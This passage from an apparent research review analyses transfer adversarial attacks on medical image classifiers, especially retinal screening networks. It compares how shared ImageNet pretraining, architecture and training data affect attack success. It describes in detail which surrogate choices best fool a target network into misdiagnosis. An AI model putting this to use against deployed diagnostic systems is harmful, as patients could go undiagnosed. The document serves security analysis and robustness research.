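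A human grader would see a patch, but the attack could matter in a service where software alone reads the photographs. Some of those systems, such as IDx-DR, check image quality first, which the experiment did not do. The researchers also pasted the patches in digitally instead of photographing them through a camera.

### Hidden weights and hidden designs

The retinal results are strong evidence that keeping a classifier's finished weights secret gives it almost no protection if an outsider can reproduce its architecture, starting weights and training data. Each training run produces different weights, but here the differences between two runs were too small to stop the attack. A developer who fine-tunes a standard network on public photographs and keeps only the final weights secret therefore hides very little that an attacker needs.

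Finlayson and colleagues did not try a surrogate with a different architecture, different starting weights or different photographs, so their experiment cannot show what happens when the attacker has to guess these. According to *adversarial medicine*, results with Inception networks were nearly identical to those with ResNet-50, so the finding does not seem specific to one design. But the page does not report an attack built on one design and tested on the other, which is the test that matters to an attacker facing an unfamiliar product.

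Finlayson and colleagues thought that guessing a model's architecture would often be easy. They wrote that nearly all the most successful published methods for classifying medical images fine-tuned one of a small set of ImageNet networks. They also expected most developers to make their architectures public, because peer review and publication play a large part in getting diagnostic tools approved. The argument is reasonable for research models, and an attacker with a short list of likely designs could train a surrogate for each. It is weaker for commercial products. IDx-DR has separate lesion detectors rather than a single fine-tuned network, and publishing an architecture does not reveal a private archive of training photographs.

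The target itself also limits how far the results generalise. The researchers built it to demonstrate an attack, and the main result for each kind of image comes from one target and one surrogate, so we can't tell how much it would vary between training runs. On the code page, the first author asks people not to use the networks for medical purposes and mentions "some big problems in these datasets", without saying what they are. Errors in the Kaggle grades would affect the baseline of 91.0%, but they could hardly explain a fall to 0.01%, since the grades were the same before and after the attack.

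The fall is also much larger than in the perturbation-size experiment by Bortsova and colleagues, where PGD at ε = 0.02 left an average AUC of 0.56 even though the attacker had the target's training photographs. In half of their pairings, the two networks had different architectures, which explains some of the difference. But their networks also all started from random weights, while both of Finlayson and colleagues' networks started from ImageNet weights.

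## When target and surrogate share ImageNet pretraining

Finlayson and colleagues' surrogate was so similar to its target that we can't tell from their result which similarity mattered most. Bortsova and colleagues varied the starting weights and the architecture separately. For both Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, they trained two networks from ImageNet weights and two from random weights, all on the same photographs (d1). They then used every kind of surrogate to attack every kind of target, with FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.02.

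The table gives the target's AUC after the attack. Each average covers two pairs of networks and both attack methods. The ranges come from the supplement by Bortsova and colleagues.

| Target started from | Surrogate started from | Same architecture: average (range) | Different architecture: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (0.94 before attack) | ImageNet | 0.00 (0.00–0.01) | 0.24 (0.16–0.32) |
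| ImageNet (0.94 before attack) | Random | 0.80 (0.69–0.90) | 0.86 (0.83–0.89) |
| Random (0.86 before attack) | Random | 0.44 (0.29–0.53) | 0.55 (0.50–0.61) |
| Random (0.86 before attack) | ImageNet | 0.63 (0.50–0.78) | 0.71 (0.69–0.75) |

When two networks shared ImageNet weights and an architecture, the attacks reversed the target's ranking almost completely, as they had for Finlayson and colleagues. With random starting weights, the same attacks left the target with an AUC of 0.44, even though the architecture and photographs still matched.

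Against a pretrained target, the surrogate's starting weights mattered more than its architecture. Attacks from a surrogate with the wrong architecture but ImageNet weights cut the target's AUC to 0.24, while attacks from one with the right architecture but random starting weights cut it only to 0.80.

The attacks did more damage when the surrogate and target had matching starting points. This effect can't be explained mainly by pretrained surrogates being better retinal classifiers, because against randomly initialized targets they did less damage than randomly initialized surrogates. They left an AUC of 0.63 instead of 0.44 with the same architecture, and 0.71 instead of 0.55 with a different one.

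A pretrained surrogate is the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target was pretrained. Against a randomly initialized target, it reduces AUC to 0.63 or 0.71, whereas a randomly initialized surrogate leaves a pretrained target's AUC at 0.80 or 0.86. The target is also likely to be pretrained. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) described starting from ImageNet weights as nearly universal practice in medical imaging in *Transfusion*.

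### How much the pairs differed

Attacks transferred better between two pretrained networks than between two randomly initialized ones in all eight available comparisons (four combinations of target and surrogate architecture, each with two attack methods). The smallest difference in AUC was 0.20, for FGSM attacks computed on DenseNet-121 and used against Inception-v3. The ranges for pretrained and randomly initialized pairs don't overlap in either architecture column.

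Sharing an architecture had a less consistent effect. A pretrained Inception-v3 surrogate reduced a random Inception-v3 target to about 0.51, while a pretrained DenseNet-121 surrogate left it at 0.69 to 0.75. But against a random DenseNet-121 target, the pretrained DenseNet-121 surrogate did slightly less damage than the pretrained Inception-v3. The same was true of random surrogates against a pretrained DenseNet-121 target. When the starting points differed, knowing that the target was a DenseNet-121 did not help the attacker.

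### Why pretraining helps both the developer and the attacker

A network trained on ImageNet has learned to detect edges, colours and textures. To fine-tune it for retinopathy screening, a developer replaces its final layer with one that scores retinopathy and continues training on retinal photographs. The network can then adapt its existing detectors instead of learning all of them from a limited number of photographs.

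Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, tested whether the specific weights learned on ImageNet matter or only their mean and spread in each layer. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 3,662 retinal photographs from three sets of starting weights and measured agreement with human grades, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.845 with ordinary random weights, 0.848 with random weights that matched the ImageNet mean and spread, and 0.888 with the real ImageNet weights. On this small collection, the benefit came from what the network had learned.

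Fine-tuning leaves much of what a network learned from ImageNet in place. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned two ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays from the same ImageNet weights and compared their internal responses to the same images. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent), similarity ranged from 0.16 in the last group of layers to 0.82 in an early one. It never exceeded 0.05 between two networks trained from random weights. The pretrained pair also had fewer errors that only one of the two networks made.

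An attack computed on one fine-tuned network therefore exploits responses that the other is likely to share. Bortsova and colleagues suggested two ways this could happen. Pretrained networks of the same architecture start with the same weights, whereas each of their randomly initialized networks started with different ones. Pretrained networks may also keep some of what they learned from everyday photographs. The second effect must play a part, because shared pretraining lowered the AUC from 0.55 to 0.24 even between two different architectures, which cannot start with the same weights.

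Some evidence also suggests that identical starting weights are not enough. Neyshabur and colleagues averaged the weights of two trained networks in varying proportions. The blends performed well in every proportion when both networks had started from pretrained weights, but badly when they had started from random weights, even if those random weights were the same. This test measures how close two solutions are rather than whether an attack transfers, so it supports the retained-learning explanation only indirectly.

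Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) tested this more directly in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*. They computed a single noise pattern on an ImageNet network before any fine-tuning, then added it to images from other tasks, such as recognising pets and cars. The pattern sharply reduced the accuracy of networks fine-tuned from that ImageNet network and barely affected networks trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks had inherited a weakness already present in the public weights.

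An attacker may therefore not need to train a surrogate on the target's task at all. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, attacked fine-tuned classifiers using only the public network, or "backbone", from which a developer had started. Their method looks for noise δ, within the limit ε, that maximises

1 − cos(B(x + δ), B(x))

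- B(x) is the list of numbers with which the public network represents the photograph x, before any final layer turns it into a diagnosis.
- cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two such lists point in the same direction.

PGD increases this quantity until the public network represents the altered photograph very differently from the original. The formula contains no label y, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the eye is diseased.

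Arakelyan's team trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between targets and surrogates. They found that having the backbone's weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the target. This is consistent with the retinal experiment, but the result may not apply exactly to retinal classifiers because the backbones were trained on images without labels, unlike the usual ImageNet weights.

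### Chest X-rays and tissue samples

Bortsova and colleagues repeated the experiment on chest X-rays and images of lymph-node tissue. The X-ray networks were tested on 14 abnormalities plus a "no finding" category, and their AUC is an average over these categories. The lymph-node networks detected breast cancer that had spread, using small patches of tissue.

| Images | AUC before attack: pretrained / random | Same architecture: both pretrained / both random | Different architecture: both pretrained / both random |
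|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.44 | 0.24 / 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.48 | 0.50 / 0.64 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.61 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.71 |

On chest X-rays, shared pretraining again helped the attacker in all eight comparisons, but by less than on retinal photographs. Surrogates with mismatched pretraining also worked better on X-rays. Surrogates trained from random weights cut the performance of pretrained X-ray targets from 0.78 to 0.55 with the same architecture and to 0.59 with a different one. Training a target from ImageNet weights therefore gave it little protection against such surrogates.

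The result was reversed on lymph-node tissue, where attacks transferred better between two randomly initialized networks than between two pretrained ones in seven of eight comparisons, and equally well in the eighth. When the target and surrogate had different architectures, the gap was small enough (0.71 against 0.75) that another round of training might remove it.

Despite the reversal, matching the target's pretraining gave the attacker either an advantage or no clear disadvantage on all three kinds of image. Pretrained surrogates cut the AUC of pretrained tissue classifiers of the same architecture to 0.61, compared with 0.71 for random surrogates. According to the supplement, this advantage came entirely from DenseNet-121; with Inception-v3, the two kinds of surrogate did about equally well. When the surrogate and target had different architectures, both kinds left an average AUC of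 0.75.

### Does the danger grow with the benefit?

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that shared pretraining helped the attacker most where pretraining had improved accuracy most, and concluded that transferability increases with the performance gain from pretraining. They reasoned that a network that gains more from ImageNet pretraining probably retains more of what it learned there, and so has more in common with other networks pretrained on ImageNet.

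Three datasets are too few to support this conclusion well, since the benefit and the danger of pretraining would rank them in the same order one time in six even if the two were unrelated. The supplement reports the two architectures separately, which allows a slightly finer check. The last column below shows how much lower the AUC fell under attack when target and surrogate were both pretrained than when both were randomly initialized. Target and surrogate had the same architecture, and the results are averaged over FGSM and PGD.

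| Images | Architecture | Gain in clean AUC from pretraining | Extra fall in AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Retinal photographs | Inception-v3 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Chest X-rays | Inception-v3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Lymph-node tissue | Inception-v3 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Lymph-node tissue | DenseNet-121 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

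On both retinal photographs and X-rays, the architecture that gained more from pretraining also became more vulnerable to a similarly pretrained surrogate. But Inception-v3 gained 0.01 on both X-rays and tissue, and shared pretraining strengthened attacks on one and weakened them on the other. Each pair of rows also comes from the same images, so the six rows are not independent tests.

The datasets also differed in ways that could affect transfer directly. The researchers trained on 39,030 retinal photographs, 43,657 X-rays and 147,456 tissue patches. Matsoukas and colleagues found that ImageNet weights help more when the medical dataset is smaller and its images look more like everyday photographs. By their measure, retinal photographs were the most similar to ImageNet of the three image types, and tissue patches were the least similar. These differences explain why the benefit of pretraining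 varied, but they also mean the three experiments cannot separate the effect of that benefit from the effects of dataset size and image type.

The size of the benefit also depends on how well the developer trains the randomly initialised networks. Raghu and colleagues trained on about 200,000 retinal photographs and found that ImageNet weights raised the AUC of ResNet-50 only from 0.964 to 0.967, and that of Inception-v3 from 0.966 to 0.967. With 5,000 photographs, the gain for ResNet-50 was 0.024. The gain of 0.08 with 39,030 photographs therefore looks large, and better training might have considerably improved the randomly initialised networks in that experiment. The same may be true of the tissue classifiers, which had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89. Matsoukas and colleagues reached 0.956 with a randomly initialised Inception-v3 on the same tissue collection, although they used more training images.

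The proposed link makes more sense if the danger of attacks between pretrained networks depends on how much those networks retain from pretraining. The gain in accuracy from pretraining is a rough and sometimes misleading measure of this. Training randomly initialized networks longer could shrink that gain, but it wouldn't change the pretrained networks, so it is hard to see how it would make attacks between them less dangerous.

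In other experiments, pretrained networks inherited weaknesses without any real gain in accuracy. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found that pretraining barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday images (95.5%, compared with 95.4% when training from scratch). But under a white-box PGD attack, the pretrained network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, compared with 57.3% for the network trained from scratch.

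Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found something similar on chest X-rays. Their Inception-v3 networks were about 98% accurate with or without pretraining. A noise pattern computed from everyday photographs changed the pretrained network's classification of about half of the X-rays, but only 22% for the network trained from random weights, even with noise twice as strong. The researchers computed each pattern using the attacked network's own weights, so neither experiment measures transfer between separately trained networks. But the experiments do show that a developer cannot use the accuracy gained from pretraining to judge how much it weakens security. In the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, the reversal on tissue disappeared when the targets had much smaller training sets, although pretraining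 still did not improve their accuracy.

### How far the retinal result can be trusted

The retinal experiment has no confidence intervals, and each average rests on only two pairs of networks. FGSM and PGD give two results per pair, but both come from the same trained networks, so they don't show how much the outcome would vary with retraining. The central finding probably still holds, because among networks of the same architecture, the highest AUC after an attack was 0.01 when both were pretrained, and the lowest was 0.29 when both were randomly initialized. Smaller differences, such as those between individual architectures, could easily be due to chance.

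Both architectures are also convolutional networks, an older type that analyses an image by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Every pretrained network of a given design started from the same public ImageNet weights, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if a developer ran ImageNet training separately, or pretrained on other images and kept the weights private.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, compared kinds of pretraining on a much larger scale, though outside medicine. They trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated pictures of faces, using six architectures, five sets of training images and pretraining on either ImageNet or face recognition. They measured how often an attack on one detector made another classify a fake picture as real, and compared pairs that were alike in every recorded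 respect except the one under study.

With AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, shared pretraining raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 11.2), and a shared architecture raised it by 22.3. With an attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and changes of scale, shared pretraining added more (21.3 points, 16.4 to 26.1) than a shared architecture (13.5). How much it helps to match the target's pretraining therefore depends partly on the attack, and the retinal experiment tried only two simple ones. Mamede and colleagues also trained each kind of detector only once, and none of their detectors started from random weights, so their figures measure how much the wrong pretraining lowers an attacker's success rate, not the effect of having no pretraining.

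## When the surrogate has different training photographs or a different architecture

In the pretraining experiment, every surrogate was trained on the same retinal photographs as its target. An attacker who can't access a company's private training photographs has to use others, and may also have to guess the architecture. Bortsova and colleagues found that each difference weakened the attack on average, but a pretrained target remained highly vulnerable to a pretrained surrogate even when the two shared no retinal photographs.

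### What each kind of ignorance costs

For the first part of this experiment, the researchers trained eight networks from random weights, four using Inception-v3 and four using DenseNet-121. For each architecture, they trained the target on d1, one surrogate on d1, one on d2, and one on half of d2. The table shows the target's AUC after attacks at ε = 0.02, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the two targets. Without an attack, the AUC was 0.86.

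| Surrogate's training photographs | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| d1: the target's own 39,030 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| d2: 39,028 others | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Half of d2: 19,514 others | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The best-informed attacker in this table lowers the target's AUC by 0.42. The fall is 0.30 when the surrogate is trained on different photographs, 0.31 when it has a different architecture, and 0.20, about half the largest fall, when both differ. In that last case the AUC is 0.66, so the target misranks roughly one pair of photographs in three, compared with one in seven before the attack.

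On retinal photographs, the effects of different data and a different architecture add together, although Bortsova and colleagues write that a difference in architecture amplifies the effect of different data. Switching the surrogate's training data from d1 to d2 raises the target's AUC under attack by 0.12 when the architectures match and by 0.11 when they don't. With only half of d2, the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the two, because the attack already does so little damage that it can't weaken much further. The AUC of 0.80 in the bottom corner of the table is only slightly lower than the 0.85 produced by shuffled noise of the same strength.

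The results differed on the other kinds of image. When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, replacing d1 with d2 raised the target's AUC from 0.48 to 0.56 on chest X-rays and from 0.41 to 0.67 on lymph-node tissue. When the architectures differed, the same change raised it by only 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. On these images, lacking the target's training images barely weakened an attack that already used the wrong architecture.

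There was little earlier evidence to compare this with. According to Bortsova and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that attacks transferred much less well between networks trained on separate sets of images, and even less well if the architectures also differed. But Szegedy and colleagues had shown the effect of separate data only for simple networks that classify handwritten digits.

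### Most of the effect comes from one architecture

The supplement by Bortsova and colleagues lists the four pairs of networks separately. Each cell below gives the target's AUC after FGSM, then after PGD.

| Surrogate | Target | Surrogate trained on d1 | On d2 | On half of d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
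| DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

These figures contradict the main text, where Bortsova and colleagues write that networks were substantially less susceptible to surrogates of the same architecture trained on different data. They add, "This held for both target architectures and both attack methods." The sentence also appears in the journal version, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and Wetstein (2021). But between two DenseNet-121 networks, changing the surrogate's training set from d1 to d2 left the AUC after FGSM at 0.45 and changed the AUC after PGD from 0.53 to 0.51. The attacks were no weaker when the attacker had none of the target's photographs. The statement holds for Inception-v3, for the half-sized set, and for both architectures on X-rays and tissue.

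Moving from d1 to d2 raised the target's AUC by 0.21 when the surrogate was an Inception-v3 and by 0.01 when it was a DenseNet-121, averaged over both targets and both attacks. Halving d2 raised the AUC by a further 0.07 for Inception-v3 surrogates and 0.26 for DenseNet-121. On average in this experiment, unfamiliar photographs therefore weakened attacks almost only when the surrogate was an Inception-v3, while having fewer of them mainly weakened attacks from DenseNet-121 surrogates.

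This result is hard to interpret. The researchers trained one surrogate for each combination of architecture and training set, and a second training run might have given a different result. Nothing in the design of DenseNet-121 obviously explains why changing the training photographs should make no difference when using a smaller set does so much harm. The results in the supplement do rule out a general claim that separate photographs of the same kind weaken every attack.

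Knowing the target's architecture also looks less valuable in the separate figures. When the target is an Inception-v3 and the attacker has only d2, a matching surrogate leaves an AUC of 0.64, averaged over the two attacks, while a DenseNet-121 surrogate leaves 0.60 and is therefore slightly more effective. Against a DenseNet-121 target, the matching surrogate is much more effective (0.48, compared with 0.72 for Inception-v3), so DenseNet-121 is the better surrogate for both targets. With half of d2, the Inception-v3 surrogate is clearly stronger against Inception-v3 and about equal against DenseNet-121. For an attacker without the target's training photographs, the surrogate's overall effectiveness mattered at least as much as whether its architecture matched the target's.

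An attacker who doesn't know which architecture to choose could compute the alteration on several surrogates at once. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tried this on four collections of medical images, one of them retinal. Combining the gradients of a whole family of networks raised the average success rate against other networks from about 81% to 92%. However, the targets belonged to the same families, so the combined attack seems to have used the target's own gradients. That would make it partly a white-box attack, and the 92% figure is probably higher than the method would achieve against an unknown network.

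### Fewer photographs, or a worse surrogate?

A surrogate trained on half of d2 very likely recognises retinopathy less well than one trained on all of it. If it has learned only roughly what referable disease looks like, its gradient points towards changes that affect its own output but may not affect a better classifier's. The rise from 0.56 to 0.75 could therefore be due to a poor surrogate rather than a lack of knowledge about the target.

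Bortsova and colleagues don't report how accurate their surrogates were, which would be the obvious check, but there are some clues. Randomly initialised networks trained on 3,906 retinal photographs reached a clean AUC of only 0.63 with Inception-v3 and 0.58 with DenseNet-121, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 on the full d1. So accuracy depends heavily on the number of photographs somewhere in this range, and DenseNet-121 may need more of them. That would fit the sharp loss when its training set shrank from 39,028 to 19,514.

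The tissue experiment supports the same conclusion. Half of its d2 still contained 73,728 patches, and surrogates trained on that half did slightly more damage than those trained on the whole. The target's AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.67 with the same architecture, and 0.71 instead of 0.74 with a different one. If a smaller training set weakened attacks by itself, it should have done so here. The X-ray results fit less well. Halving the X-ray d2 left 23,666 images, not many more than in the retinal experiment, but weakened the attack by only 0.03 or 0.04 AUC.

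If the problem is a poor surrogate, an attacker can easily improve it by starting from ImageNet weights. Pretrained networks reached a clean AUC of about 0.88 on the same 3,906 retinal photographs, so a small collection is enough to train a fairly competent surrogate this way. Bortsova and colleagues did not try a pretrained surrogate with half of d2.

The comparison between d1 and d2 avoids this problem, since the two sets are the same size and come from the same collection. But it covers only the cases where all of the photographs are shared or none are. A developer might well mix public photographs with private ones. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, studied partial overlap on everyday images. They kept the size of both training sets fixed and varied the share of images in common from 0% to 100% in steps of 25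 percentage points. The target and surrogate always had the same architecture, and the researchers repeated the main experiments five times.

Sharing more training images with the target usually helped the attacker. The correlation between shared images and the target's loss of accuracy was 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 categories each. It was 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10 it was negative (−0.43), and attackers who shared no images with the target did better than those who shared all of them. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this.

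Their experiments also varied how many categories the two networks shared, and much of the irregularity appeared when they shared few. This is rarely a problem for attacks on retinal screening, because nearly everyone uses the same five grades or the same referral threshold. They also allowed an ε of 0.3, far too large for a change to stay invisible. Even so, the CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 results both suggest that sharing training images tends to help an attack but may not.

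### A target trained on a small private collection

In the second part of the experiment, Bortsova and colleagues simulated a developer with few photographs. They trained the targets on a tenth of d1 (3,906 photographs) and the surrogates on all of d2, so the attacker had ten times as many photographs as the developer and none in common. This time they included pretrained networks, because a developer with so few photographs would almost certainly use ImageNet weights.

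| Target and surrogate both started from | AUC before attack | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Random weights | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

When the surrogate shared the architecture of a pretrained target, the attack reversed most of the target's ranking, even though the attacker had none of its training photographs. PGD nearly reversed the ranking completely, leaving an AUC of 0.08 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for DenseNet-121, while FGSM left 0.27 and 0.16. When both the architecture and the training photographs differed, the attacks on average still made the ranking slightly worse than guessing.

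Bortsova and colleagues remark that attacks on the randomly initialised targets hardly had any effect. These targets had an AUC of only 0.61, too low for any screening service to use them. The attacks could still have reduced that AUC to zero, as they did for far better networks. The most likely reason they didn't is that the targets had learned so little of what the surrogates had learned that the noise altered features they weren't using.

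A developer with a small archive of photographs needs to pretrain the network. Keeping the archive secret means an attacker must train the surrogate on different photographs, but this protects a pretrained target very little because both networks still share features learned from ImageNet.

The average of 0.45 for different architectures combines two very different results. DenseNet-121 surrogates cut the Inception-v3 target's AUC to 0.37 with FGSM and 0.22 with PGD, whereas Inception-v3 surrogates left the DenseNet-121 target at about 0.60 with either method. When all the pretrained networks were trained on d1, the Inception-v3 surrogate was the stronger of the two, cutting the DenseNet-121 target's AUC to 0.20 and 0.16. Changing the photographs therefore again weakened attacks from Inception-v3 but had little effect on those from DenseNet-121. This comparison used different networks from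 the first part, except perhaps for some reused files, so it is modest evidence that the pattern was not just due to chance in one training run.

Attacks again did the most harm on retinal photographs. When the surrogate and target shared an architecture, the same kind of attack cut the AUC of pretrained targets from 0.69 to 0.58 on X-rays and from 0.79 to 0.73 on tissue images.

Bortsova and colleagues never used a surrogate trained on different photographs to attack a pretrained target with a large training set, which is the kind of target a well-funded company would probably have. In the two closest tests, a matching pretrained surrogate reduced the target's AUC to 0.00 when both networks were trained on d1, and to 0.13 when the surrogate was trained on d2 and the target on a tenth of d1. A larger private archive might move the target further from its ImageNet weights and make it harder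 to attack, but it might also make the target more like a surrogate trained on a large collection. I expect the attack would be severe in either case, though nobody has reported the result.

### Other patients from the same source

Because d1 and d2 are random halves of one collection, they contain different patients but much the same mixture of cameras, clinics, disease and grading habits. A company's archive could differ in all of these. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems developed on private data are less susceptible to outside attackers, which is plausible, but they did not test data from another source.

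The protection could be larger or smaller in practice. The review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* names domain shift, a systematic difference between the surrogate's and target's data, as one of two critical influences on whether an attack transfers. A surrogate trained on one make of camera may rely on colours or textures that another camera doesn't produce. However, *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (2023) notes that hospitals which train models together usually standardise their images first, which makes their data more alike and attacks between their models easier. Cropping every photograph to the visible retina and scaling it to a fixed size is a mild form of this standardisation.

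Later work on fundus photographs does not appear to have settled the matter. *Universal Adversarial Framework to Improve Adversarial Robustness for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2023) trained all seven of its networks first on Kaggle's EyePACS photographs and then on APTOS, a collection of 3,662 photographs from the Aravind Eye Hospital in India. Training some networks on one collection and the rest on the other would have shown the effect of changing the source.

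The study is more useful on architecture. For each of seven networks, the researchers computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any photograph, and tested it on the other six. Five of the networks performed worse under another architecture's pattern than under their own. Agreement between DenseNet-121 and the human grades fell from 0.85 to 0.15 under the pattern from EfficientNet-B4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on the same photographs, and under those conditions an unfamiliar architecture gave no dependable protection. The researchers kept strengthening each pattern until it changed more than 90% of its own network's answers, so these attacks may have been much more visible than noise at ε = 0.02.

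Curl and colleagues used a retinal collection, but their experiments can't show the effect of changing the retinal training photographs either, because they ran their networks with ImageNet weights and no medical training.

The nearest direct test used everyday images. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected one set of images from Bing and another from Google for each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They fine-tuned 72 networks and used each one to attack all the others for the same task. Attacks worked much better when the architectures matched, even if the images came from different search engines, and most nearly failed when the architectures differed. Changing the image source mattered less, and its effect depended on the task. For cats and dogs, swapping the search engines used for the surrogate and the target made almost no difference.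 For telling men from women, surrogates trained on Bing images did better against targets trained on Google images than the other way round, perhaps because the Google networks were already less accurate.

Images from two search engines may differ less than images from two eye hospitals, because both engines cover much of the same web, or they may differ more, because hospitals follow similar protocols. The attacks also allowed noise that anyone would see. The result agrees with the small-target experiment in one respect, since in both, fine-tuned networks with the same architecture remained vulnerable to attacks made on each other when their training images differed.

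An attacker may also not know the proportion of each class in the target's training data. Alecci and colleagues tested how this proportion affects attacks. When one class made up only 20% of the images, attacks that made its members look like the majority class succeeded under every condition they tried, while attacks in the other direction were very hard. They report this for only one task and one attack method, but the proportions are close to those in screening. About 20% of the 35,126 Kaggle training photographs show referable retinopathy, compared with 41% in APTOS. If the finding also holds for retinal photographs, it would be easier to make a network trained on the Kaggle proportions miss disease than report disease that isn't there. Bortsova and colleagues balanced the two classes during training and reported only AUC, so their results can't show whether the finding holds.

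## A lesion-based screening system as the target

Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 have different layers, but each turns a whole photograph directly into a score. IDx-DR instead detects individual lesions and bases its diagnosis on them. Shah, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images by deep learning based retinal image analysis algorithms*, attacked a system of this kind with alterations computed on a surrogate, a whole-photograph network. The alterations barely affected the lesion-based system's performance but severely reduced that of another whole-photograph network. Lesion detectors may be harder to fool, but the surrogate also resembled the other whole-photograph network much more than it resembled the lesion-based system, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

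### Two routes to a diagnosis

Shah and colleagues call a network image-based if it takes in the photograph and returns the diagnosis, as in s = f(x; θ). A hybrid lesion-based system has two stages:

s = g(d₁(x), d₂(x), …, dₖ(x))

- Each d is a detector for one kind of lesion, such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages or exudates.
- g is a separate model that combines the detectors' outputs into one result.

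An image-based network needs only a grade for each training photograph, but a hybrid's detectors need examples of the lesions themselves. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that IDx-DR's developers trained each neural detector separately on small patches of photographs, using more than a million in total. The microaneurysm detector uses a bank of filters, rather than a neural network, to analyse the image at several scales.

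Earlier versions of IDx-DR relied on mathematical descriptions of every kind of lesion. In a laboratory test, adding small neural networks raised the share of people without referable disease whom the system cleared from about 60% to 87%, and it still caught about 97% of those with the disease, according to an American Academy of Ophthalmology article on AI in eye care. A doctor can also check which lesions led to the result, which Shah and colleagues consider an advantage of the design.

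### Ten photographs in 2017

*Catastrophic Failure in Image-Based Convolutional Neural Network Algorithms for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lynch, Shah and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier, smaller experiment by the same group. According to the abstract in the University of Iowa's *Resident/Fellow Research Day* (2017), the researchers used ten photographs of eyes with retinopathy and an image-based network trained on 500,000 images. They changed each photograph's label from "DR" to "normal", calculated how to change each pixel to reduce the resulting error, and repeated this 450 times in steps of 0.001.

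The noise changed pixels by an average of 0.5 to 1.3 grey levels, whereas Bortsova and colleagues' FGSM changed every pixel by about 2.5 at ε = 0.02. Even with this smaller change, the image-based network classified all ten altered photographs as normal, while the hybrid and a group of clinicians recognised retinopathy in all ten. The clinicians' answers show that the disease was still visible, but the noise may have been visible too, since a clinician can notice an odd texture and still make the right diagnosis.

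The comparison was uneven because the researchers computed the alterations using the image-based network's own gradients, which made the attack white-box for that network but only a transfer attack for the hybrid. Ten photographs is also a very small sample. A system that missed a quarter of such images would still have about a 6% chance of getting all ten right.

### A second image-based network in 2018

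The 2018 experiment was fairer because it also tested an image-based network whose gradients were not used in the attack. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Deep Learning Robustness in Medical Image Analysis* (Apostolidis and Papakostas, 2021), Shah and colleagues computed alterations on one image-based network, CNN-0, with iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD. They then gave the altered photographs to a different image-based network, CNN-1, and to the hybrid.

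Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, add that CNN-0 was modelled on AlexNet, an early image classifier, and CNN-1 on ENet, a network that labels image regions in real time. The photographs came from EyePACS. The hybrid was a system that Abràmoff's group published in 2016 and that is almost identical to IDx-DR.

Apostolidis and Papakostas report that accuracy fell by 45% for the image-based design and by 0.6% for the hybrid. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski give the same figures in very similar words, so theirs is probably not an independent check. Neither review gives the number of photographs, the size of the alterations or the accuracy before the attack. It is also unclear from either review whether 45% means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

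The 0.6% loss implies that the test set held at least about 150 photographs, because one extra mistake in a smaller set would have been a larger loss. If the set was only slightly bigger than that, the hybrid's whole loss could have come from one photograph.

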